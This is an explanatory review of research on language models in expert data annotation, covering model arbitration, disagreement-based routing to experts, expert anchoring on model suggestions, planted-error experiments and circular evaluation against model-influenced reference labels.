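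A human expert in data annotation, GPT-4o and Claude 3 each wrote a version of every annotation. GPT-5 then received the full protocol, the instructions and the three versions in random order, without being told who had written which. It could choose one of the versions or write its own. It had to justify its decision with passages from the protocol and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Two human experts then checked two small samples of GPT-5's decisions:

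| Sample | Who checked each item | Decisions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 items with the lowest confidence | One expert | 35 (87.5%) |
| 24 random items from the rest | Both experts | 24 (100%) |

Babaeipour and colleagues estimate from these results that their annotations are about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation, in which two people work without seeing each other's answers, but they didn't produce such annotations for comparison. The random sample had only 24 items, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

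The experts' task was also easier than the model's. They appear to have reviewed its decisions instead of searching the protocols from scratch, and a reviewer can confirm that everything on a list is correct without noticing what is missing. The researchers had turned to models because experts overlook details in such long documents, and the same experts could overlook them again when checking the model's list.

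This arrangement also depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. The experts overturned five of the 40 low-confidence decisions and none of the 24 others, which suggests the ratings are informative but could easily be due to chance. But in the radiology study, the three chatbots rated their confidence in their own answers from 1 to 10, and the ratings had almost no relationship to accuracy. About 88% of their most serious errors had a confidence rating of 8 or more. GPT-5 is a newer model with a different task, so its ratings may be more informative, but a team would have to verify this before using them to decide which items its experts see.

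Two of the three versions came from models, and hiding their names doesn't necessarily hide their style. If GPT-5 shares the preference for model-written text that Pakull and colleagues found in other models, the human annotator would have been at a disadvantage. Checking how often GPT-5 sided with the human, and how often it was right to, would help detect this. Independent scrutiny would also be useful because the researchers work for the company that makes the extraction software they evaluated with these annotations.

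### Models label first and a person settles their disputes

A team can compare two models' answers instead of asking one model how confident it is. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 800 claims from reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. A typical claim is that a paper lacks a comparison with an earlier method. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately labeled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine, once from the paper authors' replies to the reviewer and once from the paper itself.

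When the two models disagreed, a human annotator acted as arbiter. The article doesn't describe this annotator as a subject expert. The arbiter saw the claim, the evidence and both labels, in random order and without the models' names, and could choose either label or assign a different one.

| | Labels based on the authors' replies | Labels based on the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the models agreed | 480 (60.0%) | 459 (57.4%) |
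| Claims that went to the arbiter | 320 | 341 |
| Arbiter upheld GPT-5-mini | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| Arbiter upheld Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Arbiter upheld neither | 8.1% | 10.3% |

The arbiter disagreed with GPT-5-mini in half of the disputes, so always trusting the better model would not have produced the same decisions.

If the arbiter had been forced to choose between the two candidates, 26 claims in one set and 35 in the other, only 3% to 4% of each dataset, would have received a label the arbiter considered wrong. But each would also have counted as a success for one of the models, which would hide how often both fail. Even 8% to 10% may be an underestimate, because an arbiter shown two answers may settle for one that is merely acceptable.

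When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", two models that disagree cover both, but the expert still has no way to say that the guidelines don't settle the matter. If a physician has to label the ibuprofen answer when the meaning of "safe" is unclear, the dataset records a clear answer, and the team never learns that its guidelines need work.

Arbitration can't correct a poor choice of evidence either. After the arbiter settled every dispute, the labels based on the authors' replies matched those based on the paper for only 175 of the 800 claims, or 22%. About 20% would match by chance, given how often each of the four labels was used. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the two sources' different perspectives, since authors may concede or dispute a point regardless of what the paper literally shows. Yet anyone who wants to know whether a reviewer's claim is justified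 would get nearly unrelated answers from the two sets of labels.

### Do models disagree on the items experts find hard?

Sending disputed items to an expert makes sense if models disagree on the items that most need one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this with political texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. For two of their tasks, they recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science. Two judged whether texts presented climate change as a security issue, and three judged whether texts concerned fiscal policy. Each specialist labeled 20 texts, ten on which 13 language models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The researchers, three doctoral students, labeled the same texts.

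| Share of identical labels | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 93% | 60% |
| Between the three doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Between experts and models | 90% | 56% |

With two possible labels, random guessers would agree about half the time. The experts agreed only slightly more often than that on the texts that divided the models. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five experts and 40 texts. The texts also came from the two extremes, so the contrast would be smaller for ordinary texts.

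A larger comparison supports the same pattern. The three students and the 13 models labeled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The researchers measured disagreement among the models as

2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that chose one of the two labels. The result is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed more, the average was 0.075 for texts with a unanimous human label and 0.250 for texts that split the students. The other seven tasks gave similar figures.

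Model disagreement is a useful but incomplete signal of human disagreement. Even on texts that divided the students, average model disagreement was only half of its maximum, so sending experts only the most evenly split items would miss some texts on which people differ.

Models can also disagree on items that need no expertise. In *Peerify*, the arbiter had to settle 41.4% of objective claims, such as whether a paper reports a particular number, and 38.2% of subjective ones. The difference could be chance, but one might expect far more disputes about matters of opinion. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that the models found different passages in a long paper. A non-expert can settle such a dispute by looking up the right passage.

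When an item divides experts, it may be better to ask why it is hard to label than to let a single expert decide. If two specialists agree only 60% of the time, the final label depends heavily on which of them receives the item. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the guidelines for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the students. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

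### Using expert time to repair the guidelines

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, turned this idea into a procedure. Their material was transcripts of mathematics lessons, in which each remark by a tutor had to receive one of 29 labels for teaching moves or none. Six models first labeled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the guidelines, called a codebook. The researchers scored disagreement on each remark as

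D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. With six models, D is 0 when all agree, about 0.25 when one dissents, 0.39 when they split three to three and 1 when each chooses a different label. Unlike a simple count of dissenters, the score also rises when the models scatter over many labels.

Two education experts then helped GPT-5.6 Sol revise the codebook in three different ways:

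| What each expert did | Average time per expert |
|---|---|
| Checked the model's proposed revisions for six labels | 53 minutes |
| Answered 36 questions about unclear rules, which the model had written | 179 minutes |
| Labeled 60 disputed remarks and gave a reason for each | 169 minutes |

The same six models used each codebook to label 4,032 other remarks whose labels the experts had already agreed on. The codebook based on the experts' labels and reasons gave the highest accuracy, 64.9%. The best of four codebooks based on their answers reached 60.5%, and the codebook the experts themselves had developed over six months reached 57.8%.

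Checking the model's revisions took experts less than a third as long as labeling remarks, but the resulting codebooks were less accurate. The model had to predict which side of a disputed boundary the experts would favor, and they saw only that prediction. When they labeled remarks instead, they saw neither the models' labels nor the label that had led the software to select the remark, so their reasons gave the model information it didn't already have. Each remark took them just under three minutes.

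He and colleagues conclude that their approach can shorten months of codebook revision to days. This claim is too strong, because the two experts had already spent months discussing the same kind of material. Experts new to the task might not give such useful reasons in three hours. The experts also did the labeling last, after practice with the other two workflows. And since all three workflows used disagreement to direct the experts' attention, comparing them doesn't show whether random remarks would have worked as well.

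Still, the study shows how a small amount of expert work can affect many labels. A reason that improves the codebook can change how models label thousands of remarks, whereas an arbiter's decision settles only one. Similarly, if the physicians explained why they disagreed about the ibuprofen answer, they could give the team a rule for every answer about painkillers and kidney risk.

### When every model makes the same mistake

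Any system that sends experts only the items on which models disagree will miss errors that the models share. If two models both label the ibuprofen answer "safe" because neither accounts for kidney disease, no physician sees it.

Suppose two models agree on 600 of 1,000 items, about the same share as in *Peerify*, and 10% of these shared labels are wrong. Experts then label the other 400 items perfectly. The dataset still contains 60 errors, all on items where the models agreed, so spending more expert time on the disputed items can't remove them. A third model would expose only the errors it doesn't share, and models' errors often overlap.

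The number of such errors in practice is uncertain. On the political texts where models agreed most, experts gave the same label as a model 89.5% of the time and the same label as another expert 93.3% of the time. The gap is small, so most of the disagreement between experts and models could be ordinary variation between experts. But this comparison covers only 20 texts.

*Peerify* gives a rough upper limit on the error rate when the models agreed. Two annotators with training in computer science labeled 300 of the claims by hand, and their agreed labels matched the dataset's on 271 (90.3%). One table attributes these dataset labels to the version based on the paper, but their frequencies fit the version based on the authors' replies. The audit doesn't separate claims on which the models had agreed from those the arbiter had settled. If the sample was typical, the models had agreed on about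 180 of the 300 claims. Even if all 29 mismatches were among those, the error rate would be about 16%. The true rate is probably lower, since the arbiter must have made some mistakes too.

In the clinical audit, Pakull and colleagues report that on rating tasks, their models diverged most from the experts where the experts agreed most, which would mean that the models failed on the clearest items. But their measure penalizes any deviation more heavily when all the experts chose the same rating. By a simpler measure, the average distance from the experts' median rating, the models did slightly better on those items.

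To find errors that models share, a team has to have experts also label some of the undisputed items. The random sample in the protocol study served this purpose, but its 24 items could reveal only a high error rate. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, experts would have to check about 300 random items and find no mistakes.

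## How far do experts shift toward the model's label?

When an expert sees a model's label and gives the same one, the dataset doesn't show whether the expert checked the label and found it right or just went along with it. In most experiments, people shift toward a model's output after seeing it, sometimes by a lot. This improves the labels if people mostly follow the model when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Most labeling studies can't check this because they have no independent reference, so the best evidence comes from physicians answering questions with known answers.

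### Learning from the model or anchoring on it

Suppose a model labels the ibuprofen answer "unsafe" and gives the kidney risk as its reason. The family doctor might switch to "unsafe" after thinking through a risk they had overlooked, which is learning, or only because the model chose that label, which is anchoring. Researchers can't tell which happened from a single label, but they can distinguish the two over many items with known answers.

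In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no items, an expert working alone gets 80 right. A strong model is wrong on 10 of those 80 and right on 15 of the other 20, so the two disagree on 25 items. If the expert adopts the model's label in 60% of each kind of disagreement, they gain 9 correct labels, lose 6, and end up with 83.

A weak model is wrong on 20 of the 80 items the expert labels correctly and right on only 5 of the 20 the expert gets wrong. The two again disagree on 25 items, but an expert who switches to the model's label at the same rate now gains 3 correct labels and loses 12, leaving 71 correct.

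A more discerning expert might adopt the model's label 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. With the strong model, this expert gains 12 correct labels, loses 2 and reaches 90.

| Correct labels out of 100 | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 80 | 80 |
| Model alone | 85 | 65 |
| Expert adopts 60% of the model's labels in disagreements | 83 | 71 |
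| Expert adopts 80% when the model is right, 20% when it is wrong | 90 | 80 |

An expert who can't tell good advice from bad always ends up somewhere between their own accuracy and the model's. In general,

new score = old score + aR − bW

where R is the number of items on which only the model is right, W is the number on which only the expert is right, and a and b are the shares of each on which the expert adopts the model's label. The advice helps when a/b is greater than W/R. With the weak model, W/R is 4, so even the discerning expert, who is four times as likely to adopt a right label as a wrong one, only breaks even.

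The rate of agreement with the model doesn't show these differences. The expert who adopts 60% of the labels goes from agreeing with the model on 75 items to agreeing on 90, whichever model it is. The discerning expert ends up agreeing with the strong model on 89. If a study reports only a rise in agreement, readers can't tell which of these three experts it describes, even though their scores range from 71 to 90.

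### How well physicians tell good advice from bad

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both adoption rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The questions came from medical question sets with an answer key, which served as an independent reference. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer of a system built on Llama 4 Scout, a freely downloadable model, together with the guideline or textbook passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported the system's answer, they could keep or change their own.

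Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when only the physician or only the model was right at the start.

| | Only the model was right: physician adopted its answer | Only the physician was right: physician gave up the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All such decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Physician thought a cited passage supported the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
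| Physician thought no passage supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians showed some judgment, as they were almost twice as likely to follow correct advice as incorrect advice. Their model was also right in more than three-quarters of these disagreements. At the same adoption rates, the strong model from the example would raise an expert from 80 to about 86 correct labels, while the weak one would lower the expert to about 76.

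The cited passages are worrying because physicians who thought a passage supported the model followed the model's advice almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A passage can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians often missed the difference. But the researchers did not assign the passages at random, and physicians rated them after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have rated its sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions, and the 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%.

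No group reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering alone. The published counts suggest that little of it did. Physicians corrected 110 of their initial mistakes, all on questions the model had answered correctly. On the 44 decisions where both the physician and the model had been wrong, no physician switched to the right answer. These questions were probably harder, but reconsidering alone should have led to a few corrections.

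Even with this help, the physicians remained less accurate than the model, which was right about 87.5% of the time by the same counts. Everett and colleagues also found no sign that physicians were more accurate than the model they were using.

### Policy experts labeling interviews

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied only four expert annotators, but all were specialists in international policy, and one had particular expertise on India. They labeled transcripts of hour-long interviews with people who shape India's AI policy. The model was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024.

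In the main experiment, the experts assigned each paragraph topics from a list of 20, usually one to three. Every expert labeled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics already marked, which they were told to check and correct. Four transcripts, averaging 44 paragraphs, each went to two experts, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without.

The average kappa between the experts' labels and GPT-4's was 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with suggestions. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96.4.

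The averages hide large differences between the experts:

| | Kappa with GPT-4, without suggestions | Kappa with GPT-4, with suggestions | Words per minute, without | Words per minute, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| Expert 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| Expert 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| Expert 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

Expert 3 worked almost four times as fast with suggestions but agreed with GPT-4 barely more than without them. Time saved is therefore not a reliable sign of anchoring, though each expert's two transcripts also differed in difficulty. Expert 4 shifted the most and worked more slowly with suggestions than without. Choi and colleagues excluded Expert 4 from the speed comparison because of interruptions during the task. Including Expert 4 lowers the increase in speed from 133.5% to about 64%.

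The article reports an extremely small p-value for the shift toward GPT-4, but the test treats paragraphs labeled by the same expert as independent. A rough test on the four experts' individual changes gives p = 0.09. All four moved in the same direction and the average shift is large, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

#### Was it anchoring?

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts became anchored to the model's output. Their design supports the claim that the suggestions changed the labels, but they had no independent reference to show whether the labels became worse. An expert keeping 20 topics in mind will overlook some, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. Kappa would have risen in the same way if the experts had mostly accepted correct topics they would otherwise have missed.

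The experiment can't show how often two experts agree when both work alone, because no transcript went to two experts without suggestions. If their kappa were also around 0.44, GPT-4 would differ from an expert no more than another expert does.

In an earlier stage of the study, four experts built the list of topics. Two read only the transcripts, and the other two also received 22 topics from GPT-4. The first pair came up with 27 topics between them, while the second settled on 12 and spent most of their effort merging or deleting GPT-4's suggestions instead of adding their own.

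All four then discussed both lists and agreed on 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly in the discussion. Choi and colleagues describe the missing topics as subtle and infrequent, but one of them, civil society advocacy, had 16.4% coverage in the first set of transcripts.

Each side had only two people, so personal style could explain much of this difference. Still, it fits the concern that experts who check a model's list, as in the protocol study, may not notice what is missing. Comparing labels would not reveal these omissions.

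### Rating first, then reading the model's criticism

The policy experts saw the suggestions from the start, so there is no record of what each would have chosen alone on the same transcript. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) recorded annotators' judgments both before and after they saw a model's output. Five volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, with backgrounds in linguistics or language technology, rated 100 chatbot responses from 1 to 5 for quality. They then saw a list of the problems GPT-4 had found in each response, such as a contradiction or a lapse of common sense, and could revise their rating. They did not see GPT-4's own score.

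After annotators saw GPT-4's criticisms but not its scores, the correlation between their combined ratings and those scores rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Agreement among the annotators also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 on a similar measure. Seeing a model's criticisms can evidently move people toward its rating, even when the rating is hidden.

Some of this shift was probably learning. In one dialogue from the dataset, a hairstylist suggests starting with a short cut because the client can always go longer later. GPT-4 pointed out that a haircut can be made shorter later, but not longer. A tired annotator could easily miss this error and would be right to lower the rating after reading GPT-4's comment. The annotators changed their ratings most on responses with coherence problems, which are easy to overlook in a long conversation.

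Annotators revised a rating only when GPT-4 had reported a problem, and they mostly lowered it. In a separate check, human judges accepted GPT-4's findings for 86% of responses on average, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. Annotators who believed a false alarm may have lowered a correct rating. The researchers couldn't count such cases because they had no reference scores. They also had no comparison group that reconsidered its ratings without seeing the problems GPT-4 reported.

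Two of the five annotators moved much closer to GPT-4's scores, while another barely changed. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that those who moved most had overlooked more problems at first. They may also have been easier to persuade. The few revisions that did not bring a rating closer to GPT-4's changed a 3 to a 1 where GPT-4 had given a 2, so even these annotators had moved toward the model's score and gone past it.

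### Annotators who kept correcting the model

An experiment with an older kind of model was more reassuring. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, had 21 social science students label German tweets by whether they supported the government's pandemic measures, opposed them, mentioned them without taking a side or were unrelated. One group of seven had no help. The other two groups saw suggestions, without reasons, from BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained to choose among the four labels. For one of these groups, the software also kept retraining the model on each student's own labels.

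Students accepted suggestions at about the same rate in the first and second rounds, though the rate should have risen if they had come to trust the model too much. The group with a fixed model accepted 73% in the first round and 72% in the second. The group with the retrained model accepted 68% and 69%, although individual students varied widely. One student had accepted nearly everything in less than a second per tweet, and the researchers removed those labels.

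Students corrected many mistakes that a human reader would notice at once. For example, BERT classified a tweet about Naomi Campbell traveling in a protective suit as a comment on the government's measures, apparently because it contained the word "measures". In the group with the fixed model, students changed 99 such suggestions from "comment" to "unrelated".

A stable acceptance rate doesn't prove good judgment, however. The model had been right on 68% of a small test set, so students who accepted about 70% of its suggestions could have been rejecting mostly wrong ones, but they could also have rejected some correct ones and accepted some wrong ones. Most of the tweets had no expert label to check the students' choices against.

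The study did measure accuracy on 60 tweets that experts had labeled. Students got 71% right without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model's suggestions and 83% with the retrained model's. But the researchers had trained BERT on the set these tweets came from, and its suggestions on them were right 97% of the time in one group and 94% in the other. W in the earlier calculation was therefore close to zero, so almost any amount of trust would have improved accuracy. The result shows that good suggestions help inexperienced annotators, but it provides little evidence about the effect of bad ones.

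The 2021 article also cites three earlier studies in which suggested labels did not measurably bias expert annotators. Experts can clearly resist a model's suggestions in some tasks, especially when its mistakes are obvious. To measure how well experts resist plausible mistakes, researchers have to insert such mistakes deliberately.

### When researchers plant wrong advice

In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest experiment of this kind, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025; a different Beck) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and made some wrong on purpose. Expert labels provided the right answers.

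The share of errors that workers caught depended mostly on the kind of error. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category in the table, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the labeling rules to spot. No group worked without suggestions, so some workers might have made the same mistakes on their own. Experts would know the rules better, but a panel's hardest items are also those where a wrong label breaks no obvious rule. For example, a physician will notice a dose with an extra zero sooner than a missing question about diuretics.

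Workers who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure let more errors through than workers who only had to mark it as wrong. The first group also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A labeling tool that lets physicians accept the model's label with one click but requires a written reason to reject it could similarly discourage corrections.

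About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those with a less favorable view caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic traits. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, and neither did whether the first three suggested figures were all right or all wrong.

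#### Physicians and planted errors

Trained professionals still shift toward a model's label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

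| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones and doesn't show how the radiologists did without suggestions. Right suggestions may have raised the first column, so the full drop may overstate what the radiologists lost compared with working alone. The suggestions did not come from an actual model, and the radiologists saw only a category, without any reasoning they could evaluate.

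Other studies found effects in the same direction. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not prevent this. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Knowing that models make mistakes may not help experts much when a particular mistake looks plausible.

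In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision-support system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Trainees and fully trained clinicians also relied on the system differently. The article reports significantly higher confidence with the system than without it, but the p-value of 0.058 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

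*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much stronger effect of training. In this randomized simulation, radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from a language model. More advanced residents had less than a tenth of the odds of being swayed that less advanced residents had (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 residents took part, so the true effect could be much smaller, and the researchers want a larger study to confirm it.

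General experience may matter less to a labeling panel than knowledge of the specific item. If a model labels the ibuprofen answer "safe", the nephrologist has a specific reason to reject the label. The emergency physician may have just as many years in medicine but no such reason. The label would then mainly influence the panelists who could outvote the nephrologist.

#### Trials in which few physicians were misled

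Two randomized trials seem to show much weaker effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested pathologists with and without an image-analysis model. Adopting a wrong AI answer made their own answer worse in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. This rate is low mainly because the model was wrong in just 120 observations. Among those 120, the rate is 10%, and it would be higher still if it excluded cases that the pathologists would have misjudged anyway. This is lower than the 35% among the dermatologists, though the tasks and definitions differ.

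In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a language model prepared assessments of real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tried to tell from the physicians' notes which physicians had received one, and did hardly better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians didn't simply adopt the model's text, and it does suggest that the text did not dominate the notes. However, the notes would not show whether a physician had adopted an assessment they would have reached anyway, and the trial did not plant errors in the assessments. Physicians who examine a patient also have their own information to compare with the model's, whereas an expert labeling a written item usually sees only what the model saw.

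### Do newer models pull harder?

None of these studies gave the same experts the same items with an older and a newer model. The tasks, participants and measures also differ too much to compare the results by date. The students rejected more than a quarter of BERT's suggestions in 2021, but many of those were obviously wrong, and a newer model would probably have made fewer such mistakes.

Newer models could be more persuasive because they can explain themselves. BERT gave the students only a label, while a current model can add a fluent argument, an answer to the expert's objection and a list of sources. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues indicating that explanations written by a language model can affect what clinicians accept. Chanda and colleagues mention research in which citations raised laypeople's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were picked at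 random. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language makes people defer more, but found no study that tested this directly. A model can also mislead experts without explaining itself, since the radiologists deferred heavily when shown only a category.

Research on persuasion provides only indirect evidence about how far experts shift. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model affected users' own views. A person's opinion on a contested issue can't be checked against a correct answer, and a one-sided selection of arguments may be enough to change it. An expert labeling an item can compare the model's argument with the text, the guidelines and their own training, so labels should be harder to shift than opinions, at least when the guidelines are clear. These comparisons help less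 when a panel disagrees about how much risk is acceptable, because that question is closer to a matter of opinion.

A stronger pull toward the model's label can also improve accuracy, because newer models make fewer mistakes. Suppose an expert working alone labels 80 of 100 items correctly, and a better model is wrong on only 2 of those 80 and right on 18 of the other 20. If the expert can't tell good advice from bad, adopting the model's label in 90% of disagreements gives 94.4 correct labels on average, while adopting it in 60% gives 89.6. An expert who notices that deferring improves accuracy will probably defer more. But an expert who defers in 90% of disagreements also gives up the correct label on 90% of the items where only the expert was right, and teams hire experts to catch the model's mistakes on those items.

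## What happens to a dataset built from model-assisted labels?

When a panel labels thousands of items with suggestions from the same model, changes to individual experts' labels can add up, making some labels more common across the dataset and reducing disagreement. The model may also score better when developers test it against those labels. The most detailed experiment on these effects used crowdworkers, and very few researchers have trained a new model on assisted labels.

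### Five people, one set of suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people from Prolific (350 in the published abstract) labeled excerpts from recorded community conversations. In one dataset, New Yorkers talked about the COVID-19 pandemic and their vaccination decisions. In the other, Boston residents discussed local problems before a mayoral election. The New York dataset had 20 possible labels, such as "family and friends" for an influence on a health decision, and the Boston dataset had 41. An excerpt could receive several labels or none.

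The researchers took 200 excerpts from each dataset. In each version of the experiment, five people labeled every excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. With seven versions, this comes to about 7,000 annotations.

For the New York excerpts, one group worked without help. Three groups saw labels from GPT-4, one as a list of "suggested tags", one as the same list marked as coming from AI, and one as highlighted options in the labeling form. A fifth group saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable model. For the Boston excerpts, the researchers tested only two conditions, no help and GPT-4's plain list.

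To see how closely the majority followed the model, they calculated for each excerpt

overlap = suggested labels that the majority also chose / all suggested labels

and averaged the results. If GPT-4 suggests four labels and the majority chooses three of them plus one of its own, the overlap is 3/4. For the group without help, the calculation uses the labels that GPT-4 had produced but nobody in the group had seen.

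| New York excerpts | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions | Llama's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, at least 3 of 5 people | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| Overlap, at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| Overlap, all 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |
| Average seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 | 91 |

The first column measures overlap with GPT-4's labels, so it isn't a baseline for Llama. The ranges cover the three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions. Overlap was high in all three, including when people knew the suggestions came from AI. Unanimous acceptance was most common when the form highlighted the labels.

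Majority voting can turn a model's moderate influence on each person into a much larger change in the dataset. Suppose each of five people has a 40% chance of choosing a certain label without a suggestion and a 70% chance after seeing the model suggest it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three choose it rises from 32% to 84%.

The suggestions did not save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Annotators took longer with suggestions on the Boston excerpts too, at 84 seconds instead of 72. Assisted annotators also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain part of the difference, so it is unclear whether the suggestions themselves slowed anyone down.

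Annotators who saw model suggestions generally felt more confident and believed they understood the community's concerns better, but they failed about as many hidden test questions as annotators without them. These questions came from excerpts on which nearly everyone had agreed in a trial run, so they could detect inattention but not poorer judgment on difficult items.

### How a model's score rises without the model changing

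Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to evaluate the models. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 means a perfect match. In an invented example, three physicians mark which of 100 chatbot answers omit an important warning. Working alone, they mark 20 answers by majority vote. A model also marks 20, and 10 answers appear on both lists. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5.

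If the physicians see the model's marks first, the evaluation becomes circular:

1. The model suggests its 20 answers.
2. The physicians accept 6 of the 10 suggestions they would not have made themselves. Because they concentrate on the suggestions, they also overlook 4 of the 10 answers that only they would have marked.
3. The team saves the resulting 22 marked answers as the reference.
4. The team scores the model's original 20 marks against this reference, and 16 now match. Precision is 0.80, recall is 0.73 and F1 is 0.76.

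The new reference can also reverse a comparison between models. A second model might match the physicians' original list on 12 of its 20 marks and so score higher than the first. But if the physicians later overlooked 3 of those 12 answers, and the model marked none of the 6 they added, it scores far below the first.

| | Physicians work alone | Physicians see the first model's marks |
|---|---|---|
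| Answers marked in the reference | 20 | 22 |
| First model: matching marks | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| First model: F1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Second model: matching marks | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Second model: F1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

In the New York data, GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked without help, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's list. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's list. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 on the label for trust in community organizations. It stayed at 0.81 on the label for discussion of life after the pandemic, because the labels people chose without help already mostly matched GPT-4's.

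When the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama scored 0.62, well above either model's score against labels from unassisted people. A dataset whose labels have shifted toward GPT-4's might therefore favor Llama as well. Testing a different model from the one that suggested the labels doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

Circularity can also arise when the assisting model was trained on labels from the same source as the reference labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from an image classifier. The classifier had learned from the labels of the public X-ray collection that supplied the test images. The students' accuracy rose with help from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the collection's labels, a statistically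 significant gain. It rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% when measured against the judgment of a radiologist and two residents, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the second comparison covers only 27 images, because the panel considered the other 23 indeterminate. The estimated effects are also similar (odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16), and the three panelists had agreed poorly before discussing the images. The first gain may therefore have been partly real.

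### Were the unassisted labels any better?

A higher score against assisted labels may be accurate. If the physicians in the example had at first missed the 6 warnings they added, the original score of 0.50 was too low. Schroeder and colleagues don't claim that the unassisted majority was correct. Crowdworkers had shown only low to moderate agreement on the task in a trial run, and there was no outside check. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may sometimes have applied a different concept from the one people had in mind, as on "health education and support", where its F1 score against unassisted labels was only 0.20.

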